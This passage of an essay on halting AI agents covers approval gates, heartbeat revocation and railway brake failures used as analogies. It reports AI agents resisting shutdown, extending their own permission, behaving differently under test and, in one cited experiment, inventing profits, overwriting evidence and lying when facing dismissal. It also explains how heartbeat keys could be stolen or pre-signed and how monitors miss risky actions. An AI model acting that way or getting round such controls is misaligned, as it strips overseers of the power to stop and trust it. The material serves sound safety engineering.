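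How often the leak occurs depends heavily on the task. In a public set of customer-service tasks, models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time, and the pattern from the main experiment did not occur. But when Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two separate consequences, such as releasing software and announcing it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. The figure of 215 in 1,200 therefore doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use, but a company whose agents do paired jobs should expect the leak. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures from users of these frameworks. They cover repeated actions, failed cancellations and muddled approvals, but none describes an action that was carried out while a person was deciding.

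### A gate that remembers what was cancelled

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework. Each request to the gate carries the number of the run, a key that identifies the action, and a note of whether it needs approval. The gate makes its checks in a fixed order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the repeat.
3. If somebody has rejected the action, it refuses.
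4. If the action needs approval, it holds the request until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

The first check handles orphans and zombies that reach the gate late, because it works no matter which leftover piece of the program is still running. The second handles repeated actions, and holding the request prevents the sibling leak. None of the 1,200 live runs leaked with the gate in place. The gate also blocked all the failures that Khan had found in the six frameworks, and it added about a thousandth of a second to each action.

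"Refund order 5512" is a good key because any repeat of that refund will have the same key. If the program creates a new key for each attempt, the gate cannot detect a repeat. If two different refunds share a key within one run, the gate blocks the second, which is annoying but visible.

The gate works only if every effect passes through it. Khan's strongest safeguard against a developer forgetting to connect a tool is to have the operating system block all network connections except the one to the gate. The forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time anybody uses it, instead of bypassing the gate unnoticed. Files and memory shared with other programs need separate restrictions.

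The gate also cannot affect an action after releasing it. It cannot recall a payment or undo the first half of a two-part change, and Khan lists both as outside its purpose. An operator who cancels a run therefore knows that the gate will release no more actions from it, but not what happened to those already released.

### Work that outlives its authority

A controller can stop an agent without stopping everything the agent started. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a case in which the task's status is "cancelled", the agent's process has exited, and its token is no longer valid. Earlier, the agent had made a reservation with an outside service and placed a message in a queue, which accepted it while the agent still had permission. A worker on another machine then picks up the message and turns the reservation into a purchase.

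The controller's three observations were all true, but none applied to the message. A cancelled task means that one service has accepted a request to cancel. Under two widely used protocols, MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for connecting them to each other, such a request guarantees only an attempt, since it may be too late to stop the remote work. A dead process means that one program on one machine has ended. A revoked token no longer works, but the agent may have used it earlier to obtain another token or to start a job that never checks the original token again.

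Zhu and Wang ask only whether the authority that the controller has withdrawn can still cause anything new. They do not require shutting down everything the agent ever touched, because the worker in the example may also serve a second customer, whose orders are still valid.

The procedure first records that the authority has ended, so that nobody can issue more permissions under it. Each service then sets a fence, which is a lasting rule against accepting anything more under that authority, and lists what it accepted before the fence was set. Work that another valid authority covers can continue only after a new decision places it under that authority.

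Checking queues and outboxes can miss a message in transit, because the sender's outbox may be checked just after the message leaves and the receiver's queue just before it arrives. Each message between services therefore has its own number. The sender records the number once, and the receiver records one outcome: accepted, refused or expired. If senders recorded twelve messages under the old authority and receivers recorded only eleven outcomes, one message is still unaccounted for.

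The procedure ends in one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent**: every service has its fence, every message has an outcome, and nothing new can take effect under the old authority.
- **Not-Quiescent**: there is evidence of something still live, such as a job in a queue.
- **Indeterminate**: the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

Neither of the last two ever changes to the first just because time has passed. This is the most useful rule in the scheme, and a company can adopt it without the rest. Dashboards commonly turn green after a period without errors, but a service that has lost its connection also reports no errors.

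So far the evidence for the scheme is mostly logical. Zhu and Wang prove that it works under stated assumptions, including a complete list of the services involved. They also ran 17 test cases without any real outside services, all with the expected results. A job already on the schedule still took effect when the tests only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority, but it did not when they added fences. The hard part in practice will be the services, because one that offers no fence, no expiry and no way to ask what it has accepted can never contribute to a Quiescent verdict. An agent that has sent work to such a service may stay Indeterminate permanently.

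Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested part of this problem on real machines in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. They withdrew an agent's permission by sending notice to two receivers, each of which had to pass it to four gates. Both receivers confirmed and stored the notice. The experimenters then blocked one receiver's path to its gates. Of the 225 calls that followed, 112 reached those four gates, which let them all through, and every one took effect. This share doesn't indicate how often such faults occur, because it reflects how the experimenters had divided the calls. The result does show that a notice can be delivered and stored while half the gates remain open. In a further test, in which an AI agent chose its own calls, 145 actions took effect after the withdrawal, compared with none when the notice reached the gates.

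Heartbeats avoid this failure because a gate that receives no new heartbeat refuses requests once the last one expires. They do not stop the queued message, which a service accepted while the heartbeat was still valid.

### A refund stopped halfway

Suppose an agent handles returns for an online shop. To process one return, it has to refund £80 to the customer through a payment service, then change the order in the shop's database from "paid" to "refunded". Its heartbeat expires between the two steps. The customer has the money, but the database still shows an ordinary paid order.

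Because the payment service belongs to another company, the two changes are not in one database, and the designer cannot group them so that either both happen or neither does. The designer therefore has to choose whether the agent should stop at once, finish the job or undo it.

An immediate halt is the easiest to enforce, because the gate refuses everything. But if the halt comes after the agent sends the £80 and before it marks the order "refunded", the next person or program to look at the order may send another £80. Reversing the two steps is worse, because a halt between them would leave the customer unpaid and the order marked "refunded", so nobody would think to check it. It is better for the agent to mark the order "refund pending", send the money, and then mark the order "refunded". A halt at any point then leaves the order untouched, completed, or marked "refund pending", which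 shows that it needs checking.

Even so, a refund marked "pending" may or may not have been paid. The agent program may have stopped after the gate released the payment and before the payment service replied. Under Khan's rules, the gate will refuse a second attempt as a repeat, which prevents a double refund but could leave the customer with nothing. Somebody has to check with the payment service whether the refund was paid, and until the service replies, the verdict on this refund is Indeterminate.

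The agent could avoid leaving the job half done by marking the order "refunded" before it stops, as a train clears a tunnel before stopping. This is clearly the best result if the heartbeat failed because of a network fault. But the gate can't distinguish a fault from a deliberate stop. The controller may have withheld the heartbeat because a forged email had tricked the agent into making the refund, in which case marking the order "refunded" would make the fraud look routine.

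One way round this is to have a small ordinary program do the last step instead of the agent. The program checks with the payment service whether order 5512 was refunded and copies the answer into the database. This is correct even if the refund should not have been made, because the program only records whether it was. The program can also add a note that the agent stopped partway, so that a person reviews the order. If the £80 has not been sent, the program must not send it, because that would be a new payment made after permission had ended.

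Undoing what the agent has done is often the riskiest choice, although it sounds the most cautious, because it can require a new action with its own risks. Changing a database entry back is easy if nobody else has altered it in the meantime. But once an £80 refund has reached a customer's account, the shop can recover it only by charging the customer. The card may have expired, or the customer may have been owed the money all along. An agent that has just lost its permission to act should not make that charge.

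| Choice | Result for the £80 order | Main risk | Who should authorise it in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at once | Money sent, order "pending" | Unfinished orders pile up unseen | The controller, who also names a person to clear them |
| Finish the step | Money sent, order "refunded" | A wrongful refund looks normal | The person responsible for the shop's accounts, for listed steps only |
| Undo | A new £80 charge to the customer | The shop takes money it owes | Someone entitled to charge customers, order by order |

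Authority to finish a step has to be granted beforehand, because nobody may be available when the signal fails. It also has to come from someone entitled to grant it. The controller's right to stop the agent does not include a right to alter the accounts or charge a customer's card. The permission should name the step, the program that may carry it out and a time limit, much as the ABB controller allows its motors about a second. With a 40-second exposure window and 20 seconds for closing steps, the last change could come 60 seconds after the heartbeat stopped, and whoever sets the window has to account for that total.

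For a shop like this, the sensible default is to halt the agents immediately, bring the records up to date with the small program, and undo nothing automatically. If 1,000 agents lose their heartbeat together and 2 per cent of them are between the two steps, 20 orders need attention. At five minutes each, one person could deal with them in less than two hours. A hospital or a power company might choose differently, because a half-finished change there could hurt somebody before anyone had time to clear it up.

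## When the signal continues although it should have stopped

A missed stop is more dangerous than a false stop because the agent carries on as usual and nobody has a reason to look. A false stop is easy to notice, since work halts and somebody complains. Missed stops have four main causes.

| Cause | How it happens to an agent | Sign | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal is trapped | A service acts on permission it checked hours ago | Effects with no recent heartbeat behind them | Check at every use, and let stored permission expire |
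| The signal measures the wrong thing | The heartbeat program runs, but nobody is supervising | Heartbeats continue while alerts pile up unread | Require regular evidence of supervision |
| The wrong party produces the signal | A thief, a forgotten script or the agent itself renews permission | Renewals missing from the controller's records | Keep keys and timers out of the agent's reach |
| People override the stop | Staff approve by habit, or switch the check off | Approvals within a second or two; overrides with no end date | Ask less often, and make overrides narrow and short |

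### A newspaper in the hose

On 23 January 1963 a boat train to London was approaching Seven Kings, near Ilford, when the driver braked and felt the coaches pushing the locomotive forward. The train passed a red signal and hit a stationary electric train at 10 to 15 miles an hour. The collision slightly injured seven passengers and seriously injured a guard. Examiners later found a crumpled sheet of newspaper in the vacuum hose at the front of the third of the seven coaches.

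The paper had acted as a one-way valve. The Ministry of Transport's *Collision near Seven Kings Station* (1963) explains that the paper lay just outside a metal grid, about four inches inside the hose. When the locomotive drew air out of the pipe, the flow pulled the paper off the grid and air could pass, but when the driver let air in to brake, the flow pushed the paper back against the grid. In tests, the vacuum disappeared from the first two coaches in four seconds but took 33 seconds to disappear from the whole train. In a similar train with a clear pipe, it took about nine.

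Before departure, the gauges had read 21 inches on the locomotive and 20 in the guard's van, both normal. A gauge shows the vacuum in the pipe, but not whether air can get back in.

The inspector, Colonel Reed, could not say to what extent the newspaper had kept the brakes off that day. He thought the driver had probably been going faster than he admitted, and had been slow to notice the weak braking. Somebody had probably used the newspaper to seal a hose that was frozen too stiff to bend onto its plug. Reed suggested moving the grid to the end of the hose, where it would leave no room for a wad of paper.

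Air-braked trains had a similar weakness. Each vehicle has a cock at either end of its brake pipe, so that staff can uncouple it without setting off the brakes. If they forget to reopen one, the driver cannot apply the brakes on any vehicle behind it. *Westinghouse Brakes*, a 1909 article in the New Zealand magazine *Progress*, blamed closed cocks for eight of eleven accidents in the country. The article gave no dates for the accidents and was promoting an invention that a new company hoped to sell.

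The invention was still a good one. Pearson, the government railways' locomotive engineer, moved the valves into the hose couplings, so that joining two hoses opened the pipe and locked it open. If the train broke apart, the valves stayed open and the brakes came on. The Westinghouse company had suggested only moving the cocks out of passengers' reach. According to the article, that would have made shunters even more likely to forget them.

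More than a century later, a sleeper train ran away through Edinburgh because a brake cock was closed. *Loss of brake control on a sleeper train approaching Edinburgh* (2020), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how the crew divided the train at Carstairs and checked that the brake pipe was continuous. The driver and a shunter then struggled for several minutes to push an electrical plug into the first coach. The handle of the brake cock was just below the socket, and one of them almost certainly knocked it shut without noticing.

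This sealed air at full pressure into the coaches' brake pipe, which held their brakes off. When the driver tried the brakes soon after leaving, the train slowed from 70 to 59 miles an hour, but only the locomotive was braking. Its brakes alone were not enough on the descent into Edinburgh. The train manager pressed a passenger alarm, which released air on the coaches' side of the closed cock, and the train then stopped about 650 metres beyond its intended place, with nobody hurt.

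RAIB points out that any leak would have tended to apply the coach brakes, but the coaches were new and hardly leaked. Steam railways burned coal to overcome such leaks, but the leaks also gave modest protection against a trapped signal. Software has no such leaks, so a stored permission lasts until its expiry time, or indefinitely if it has none.

The investigators recommended doing the brake test after all the coupling work and reviewing the design of the cock. Stewart (2021), at the rail regulator, reported in a letter that the first recommendation had been implemented.

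### Permission that a service has stored

A database may check an agent's heartbeat only when the agent opens a connection, then accept commands over that connection for hours, even if the heartbeat stops a minute later. To find such cases, each service can record the age of the heartbeat that authorized each effect. With the 40-second window used earlier, any effect authorized by an older heartbeat comes from trapped permission.

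The remedy is to check at every request. In Deochake's trials with a real model, these checks added 0.71 per cent to the running time, so speed is seldom a good reason to skip them. If a service can't check each request, the gate can close its connections when the time limit expires.

Deochake's scheme can also create this problem if a company adopts it in stages. Deochake suggests giving web tokens a long life, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeat is supposed to end the permission much sooner. But a service that hasn't been updated may check only the token and ignore the heartbeat, which increases the exposure there from an hour to a day. Tokens should therefore stay short-lived until every service that accepts them also checks heartbeats.

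Deochake also offers a version for machines without a reliable clock. Each heartbeat carries a number, and a service accepts it only if that number is one to three higher than the last one it received. This blocks replays, but an unused heartbeat never expires. An agent could store as many as three and use them a month later if the service had received nothing newer. An operator who chooses this version needs another way to end permission on a set date.

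A person's approval can also last longer than it should. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that the coding tools Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish approval of one action from approval for a session or longer. If a user approves a test script for a whole session and the agent later rewrites the script, the old approval may cover whatever the new version does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out.

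An approval should therefore contain a fingerprint of everything it covers, including the contents of any script. The gate recomputes the fingerprint just before releasing the action and prompts the user for a new approval if it has changed.

Pearson's coupling suggests a way to prevent omissions. If an agent can reach a service only through the gate, connecting the service also connects the check, so nobody has to remember to add it. The Edinburgh alarm suggests keeping a second stop beyond any possible blockage. For an agent, this could be an administrator at the payment service who can block the agent's account there, even if the company's own gate has stopped passing on refusals.

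### The weight of a driver's legs

A dead-man control should stop a train if its driver collapses. The driver has to keep a handle or pedal pressed, and letting go applies the brakes. A Department of Transport report describes one on a vacuum-braked British train, where the driver held down the throttle control while applying power. Five to seven seconds after the driver released it, the device cut the power and let air into the train pipe.

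On 31 January 2003 a four-car passenger train left Waterfall, south of Sydney, and accelerated until it overturned at about 117 kilometres an hour on a curve with a limit of 60. The driver and six passengers died. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, the driver had very probably become incapacitated soon after leaving the station. Railway Gazette reports that a separate commission of inquiry attributed this to a cardiac arrest.

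The train's dead-man pedal had to be held in a middle position, and too little or too much pressure would apply the brakes. The driver weighed about 118 kilograms. Investigators had three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight act as unconscious drivers in a simulator, and found that the weight of their legs alone could hold the pedal in place. They concluded that this had probably happened at Waterfall.

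The railway had known of the problem for more than 14 years. In November 1988 an instructor reported that the weight of his legs held the pedal down. The manufacturer first replied that it could not reproduce the effect, then conceded in 1991 that a driver heavier than 115 kilograms could theoretically cause it. Letters and risk assessments followed, but nobody improved the pedal.

Conscious drivers could defeat the pedal as well. Investigators looked under the desks of 29 other cars, and in every one they found wear marks consistent with someone wedging a flagstick against the pedal. They had no evidence that the driver at Waterfall had ever done this. The train's other safeguard was its guard, who could have applied the emergency brake but had not been trained to recognise a speeding train.

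The pedal measured pressure, which usually comes from a conscious driver but doesn't have to. A heartbeat likewise shows that a program is running, not that anyone is supervising the agent. Deochake states that the scheme does not detect misalignment. The heartbeats continue even if the monitoring program that should detect it has crashed or the night shift has gone home.

### Asking for evidence of supervision

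Railways added a vigilance control, which responds if the driver neither operates the controls nor acknowledges the device for a set period. It shows a light, then sounds a warning, then applies the brakes. The more advanced kind takes account of the driver's ordinary tasks and the train's speed, and can complete this cycle in less than a minute. At Waterfall, the train overturned about 70 seconds after full power was applied. An expert report for the inquiry concluded that such a device would have prevented the accident.

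The NSW Ministry of Transport investigators warned that a vigilance control could not fully replace the dead-man pedal, because on another stretch of line a train could overturn before the control's cycle finished. An earlier report by the ATSB, Australia's transport safety bureau, doubted that vigilance controls would work as well on busy city lines, where drivers already have a lot to do.

A designer can build a similar arrangement for an agent by adding a supervision lease alongside the heartbeat. The supervisor renews the lease by doing part of the job, such as dealing with an alert or reviewing some of the agent's recent actions, and the heartbeat program sends heartbeats only while the lease is current. If the lease lasts 30 minutes and the supervisor leaves just after renewing it, the agent can keep causing effects for up to 30 minutes and 40 seconds. A ten-minute lease reduces that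 to 10 minutes and 40 seconds, but needs 48 renewals in an eight-hour shift instead of 16. A warning shortly before the lease ends, like the driver's light and buzzer, prevents some of the extra false stops.

A button marked "I am still here" is a poor test of attention because people can press it without looking at the agent's work. Somebody will eventually write a script to press it, which would defeat the check in the same way as the wedged flagstick. It is better to ask a question that requires looking at the work, such as which of three summaries describes the last payment. A correct answer shows that the person is paying attention, but not that they can tell what the agent is about to do.

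Monitoring software can supply evidence too. The protocol from Gosmar and colleagues, described earlier, records an agent's health and task separately from whether its process is alive, and can mark an agent that is running but making no progress. It also lets a guardrail or an operator overrule the agent's own reports. A heartbeat program could read the monitoring reports and stop sending its signal when a guardrail has quarantined the agent. It should also stop if those reports no longer arrive, because otherwise a crashed monitor would look the same as one with no problems to report.

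### Keys, timers and automatic renewal

A heartbeat can be trusted only if no one but the parent can sign it. The secure hardware on which Deochake relies signs messages without revealing the parent's heartbeat key. But in the published scheme, the parent computes that key from its identity key. If the identity key is in ordinary memory, an attacker who copies it can compute the heartbeat key and the keys of all the children. Either both keys should be kept in the hardware, or the hardware should generate the heartbeat key independently.

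Even then, the hardware may sign heartbeats for anyone who controls the computer it is attached to. An intruder who cannot copy the key might request heartbeats for every period of the next 30 days. At ten-second intervals, that is 259,200 heartbeats, or about 44 megabytes. Signing them all would take about 13 seconds at the speed Deochake measured on a workstation, though secure hardware may be slower. Services would reject a heartbeat sent before its period but accept it once the period began. Hardware with its own protected clock can prevent this by signing only for the current period.

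Services can also limit the damage by giving the parent's public key an end date. If the key lasts a day, a stolen one becomes useless within a day, even at a service that never receives notice of the theft. But the parent then has to issue every child a new credential daily, because the binding depends on the key. A service that loses its connection for longer than a day would refuse everybody.

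If a service accepted a heartbeat that the controller never sent, that is a sign that the key was stolen. Comparing the service's records with the controller's will reveal such a heartbeat, if the thief can't alter either set. But while the controller is still sending, a forged heartbeat for the same period looks genuine, so the theft may not be detectable until the controller stops.

Automatic renewal can also keep the signal going when it should have stopped, even if nobody has stolen anything. Heartbeats have to be automatic, since nobody can press a button every ten seconds. But teams often automate the renewal of longer permissions too, after one expired overnight and stopped something important. A scheduled script can then keep renewing the agent's access after the project has ended and the staff have moved on. A final date that no program can extend prevents this. For example, the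 heartbeat might last 40 seconds and the supervision lease 30 minutes, while the whole permission ends on Friday unless a named person grants another week.

An agent that can run commands may also be able to extend its own permission by editing the file that holds the expiry time or changing the renewal script. An agent told to repair a failing job might do this without trying to escape, because it finds "permission expired" in the error log and fixes it like any other fault.

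The service or the gate should therefore hold the expiry time, under an account that the agent can't use. An assessor can list every account that can change the expiry time, then check whether the agent can obtain credentials for any of them, directly or through a sub-agent. A change to the expiry time that is missing from the controller's records deserves as much attention as a stolen key.

### Releasing the brake by hand

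Every automatic stop needs a manual release, and people use it most when the stop has been a nuisance. For example, the Great Western used 25 inches of vacuum and other companies used 21, and this mismatch made pulling the release cords routine. Staff were right to pull them, but they learned to treat a brake that would not release as an ordinary irritation.

In June 1988 a passenger's alarm stopped a commuter train on its way into Paris. While resetting it, the driver accidentally closed a cock in the brake pipe, which kept the brakes on. The driver thought this was a fault and released the brakes by hand, leaving the train with very little braking power. It ran into a stationary train at the Gare de Lyon, killing 56 people.

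The French transport minister, answering Schwartzenberg's written parliamentary question (*Question écrite n° 746*), said that the railway would remove or conceal outside cocks, levers and handles whose misuse could endanger safety, and that it had strengthened the checks that follow any work on the brakes. Concealment suits a handle that staff rarely need, but Pearson's approach of linking the handle to the job is better for one they use every day, because people forget what they can't see.

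The great merit of the British release cord was that its effect did not last. The next engine to draw a vacuum emptied the chambers again and restored the brake. A software override, by contrast, usually stays in force until somebody remembers to remove it. A safer override covers a single agent, ends by itself after, say, an hour, and records who used it and why.

Frequent overrides indicate a fault elsewhere. If one team sends heartbeats every 30 seconds and another team's service refuses any older than 20 seconds, healthy agents will keep stopping and somebody will switch off the check. Telling staff to leave it on will achieve little until the two teams agree on their settings. British Railways dealt with its own mismatch by making 21 inches of vacuum the standard.

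### Approving by habit

Many agents ask a person before doing anything risky, and a person who has approved the last hundred requests is likely to approve the next. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved the agent's actions in advance, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Since people mostly report what goes wrong, these figures do not show how often a review prevents damage.

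*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that Anthropic and Perplexity have identified "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability. It also cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users both approve automatically and interrupt their agents more often. Some may have stopped checking each step in order to watch the work as a whole. But *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a program should not treat a long run of approvals as a wish to be asked less.

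The most direct remedy is to ask people about fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day to review with one that sends five hundred. At 30 seconds each, the reviews take two and a half minutes in the first system and more than four hours in the second, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end of those four hours.

To reduce the number of approval requests, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and referring only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can undo them. A sorting error can let a harmful action through unseen, so the list of automatic approvals should be short at first and reviewed regularly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection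 Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents, which found that permissions set in advance may not fit later situations.

The remaining requests should describe consequences. A reviewer learns more from "Delete 4,312 files, no backup" than from the command itself, and *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action is recoverable. Sometimes the important fact lies outside the action, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out. Making a folder public may be harmless, but if the agent copied the customer list into it ten minutes earlier, the request should include that fact.

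When a user refuses a command, the refusal has to cover other commands that would have the same result. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way after a user denies permission. Khan's gate recognises a rejected action by its key, but a different command with the same effect may have a different key. The gate should identify the action by what it would change, such as the file or the account.

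*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that the person overseeing an agent is usually also trying to get a job done with it. That person loses time with every refusal. For large payments or deletions, a company can give the decision to somebody who is not waiting for the result, and refuse any request that nobody answers in time. It can also check how long reviewers take, because someone who approves a complicated database change in two seconds has not read it and is probably receiving too many requests.

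## Where a learned system differs from a train

The comparison with the brake has so far treated the agent as the train, which keeps moving until it is stopped. This is the comparison's weakest point, because an engineer can calculate what a train will do when the brakes go on, but nobody can do the same for a trained AI model when its permission runs out, or when it detects that this is about to happen.

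### What an engineer can read

To predict where a train will stop, an engineer needs its speed and the rate at which the brakes slow it, which depends on its mass, the slope and the pressure on the pistons. If that rate is *a*, a train travelling at speed *v* covers a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops. The vacuum brake's makers advertised a stop from 50 miles an hour in 200 yards on level track, which means the train lost about 4.5 feet per second of speed every second. From 60 miles an hour, the same train would need 288 yards. Going down a slope of 1 in 75, like the one at Armagh, it would need about 221 yards from 50 miles an hour, because gravity cancels roughly a tenth of the braking. If half the brakes fail on the level, the distance doubles.

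A hidden fault can make the calculation wrong, as the newspaper in the hose did at Seven Kings. But examiners could find the newspaper and measure its effect, which didn't depend on whether the train was being tested, whereas a learned system may behave differently under test.

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model from 2026, has about 27 billion of them. Anyone can download and read them all, but none of them shows whether the model will accept a stop. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes training as a vast automated process of trial and error, and says that even the engineers overseeing it have little idea what goes on inside the trained model.

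Interpretability researchers study those inner workings directly and have made some progress. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) cites research indicating that models learn to represent the relevant features of a situation. But a controller who knows that a model represents theft, for example, can't tell from that how often the model will steal. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why some models had resisted shutdown, the decisive evidence in Thorstad's account came from changing the instructions and observing how the models behaved.

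### Inferring a tendency from behaviour

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is the closest thing they have to a gauge. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models realistic work scenarios that contained no harmful instructions and always offered a safe way to do the job. Another model judged the results. On average, the models took a risky action, such as leaking private data or deceiving somebody, in 20.9 per cent of scenarios. They at least considered one in 24.8 per cent, so the written reasoning showed some bad options that the models then rejected. But according to Perez, specialists regard readable reasoning as a fragile source of evidence that may disappear.

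Tests reveal less if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 through 400 scenarios twice, telling it once that the setting was real and once that it was simulated. It took risky actions in 85 of the "real" scenarios and 75 of the "simulated" ones. They treat the difference as a genuine effect, but a gap of ten scenarios in a single model could easily be chance. Perez cites clearer evidence that tests can miss things. In that work, researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password.

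In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how recognisable shutdown tests are. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and recorded how models responded. Two other models then read the transcripts and estimated the probability that each came from a test. The average estimate was about 0.95 for tests built from one standard set of programming tasks and 0.98 for another. For tests built from real developers' conversations it was 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. Realistic material therefore makes a test much harder for an outside judge to spot, but the experiment did not measure whether the tested models themselves recognised it.

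### What the controller cannot tell

A controller who can't read the agent's state may not know when to withhold the heartbeat. Chen and colleagues applied Llama Guard 4, a model that screens for unsafe behaviour, to 400 records of GPT-4.1 at work. Eighty of the records contained risky actions. Llama Guard 4 flagged six records, only one of which was among those eighty, so a controller who relied on it would have let the agent continue in the other 79 risky cases.

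Other monitors may do better. Perez describes a 2026 study of agents that drift into a violation through small steps that each look sensible. A simple monitor caught most violations three or four steps before they happened. That is useful if each step takes an hour, but at one step a second it gives less than four seconds' notice, compared with the 40-second exposure window in the earlier examples.

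An agent can also corrupt the evidence. In an experiment that Perez cites, financial agents facing dismissal invented profits, overwrote the data that would have exposed them, and denied it when questioned. Records of an agent's actions are therefore safer where the agent cannot change them.

Past tests are also a weaker guide to how a learned system will behave in a new situation than they are for a train. After Armagh, Hutchinson could learn what a hand brake would do by taking a similar train to the same hill, and he could have calculated what it would do on a steeper one. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), whose argument Thorstad sets out, considered a learned agent whose training fixes its goals only in the situations it has met. They assumed that every set of goals consistent with the training is equally likely. If the agent values distant rewards almost as highly as immediate ones, then for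 any set of goals that makes it accept shutdown in a new situation, swapping two of the rewards gives an equally likely set that makes it refuse. With one alternative to shutting down, the chance that it accepts is then at most a half, and further alternatives reduce it.

Thorstad objects that lessons learned in one case carry over to others. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because it is new, and today's models also apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. This is a good objection, and it makes the assumption of equal likelihood hard to believe. But the lessons carry over unevenly. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, Qwen failed to stop 0.9 per cent of the time on one set of programming tasks and 11.7 per cent on another. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the two tests presented the request and scored the reply.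 Even so, a company that had tested only on the first set would have badly underestimated the failure rate on the second.

### An agent that expects to be stopped

A train driver slows down when expecting a red signal, but the train itself has no expectations. Like the driver, an agent may act on what it expects the controller to do.

This can happen without any hostility. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that learns from rewards. It gets 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, so it should learn to go outside. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for an outdoor job falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. An AI agent that often lost its heartbeat while using one service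 could similarly learn to avoid that service, if its developers trained it on the results.

Their remedy is for the agent to learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods already do this. A method called Q-learning estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward, *r*, plus the value of the best action available next. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the action that the agent actually takes next:

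$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here *s′* is the next situation, *a′* an action in it, *Q* the estimated value, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If an operator forces the robot to stop, Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate, so the stop lowers the value of whatever led to it. Q-learning ignores the forced action and uses the action with the highest estimated value instead. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and a modified Sarsa can both be interrupted safely in this sense. The proof assumes that the agent repeatedly visits each of a limited number of situations, so interruptions must not be frequent enough to prevent it from exploring. The proof covers what an agent learns from being interrupted, but a language model can also learn about off switches by reading about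 them.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent that reasons about its off switch would leave it alone. Their robot is considering an action whose value to a human, *U*, is uncertain. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's gain from asking is

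$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

where E is the average over the values the robot thinks possible, and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an action does 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance that it does 10 units of harm. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Asking a human who always judges correctly is worth 6, because the human blocks the harmful case, so the robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. If the human judges wrongly in a fraction *e* of cases, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is less than 2 when *e* exceeds 0.4. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of its action will ask only if the human is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. When the possible good and harm are equal in size, the robot defers only to someone it expects to make fewer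 mistakes than it would.

People would sometimes want a learned system to refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident agent could treat its operator like the toddler. Later work has extended their off-switch game without removing this difficulty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) again concludes that a robot too certain of what an irrational person wants has less reason to defer.

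The game also fits a deliberate stop better than a lost heartbeat. The robot defers because it learns something about the action from the human's decision, and it would learn nothing from a lightning strike that switched it off. A missing heartbeat could be a deliberate stop or an accident. At the earlier figures of 1 per cent message loss and a limit of three misses, a single agent would have about three false stops a year. If the controller also stopped it deliberately once a year, about three in four stops would be false, and an agent reasoning like the robot might see little reason to defer to a missing heartbeat. This is another reason to have the service refuse the agent's requests instead of relying on the agent to stop.

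### Thornley's theorems

Thornley considers agents in general, and uses words such as "want" and "prefer" only to describe how they act. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the chance of a press is 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone and 20 per cent if it tries to prevent a press. Under the conditions of the first theorem, an agent that even slightly prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, as long as doing so has no downside for it.

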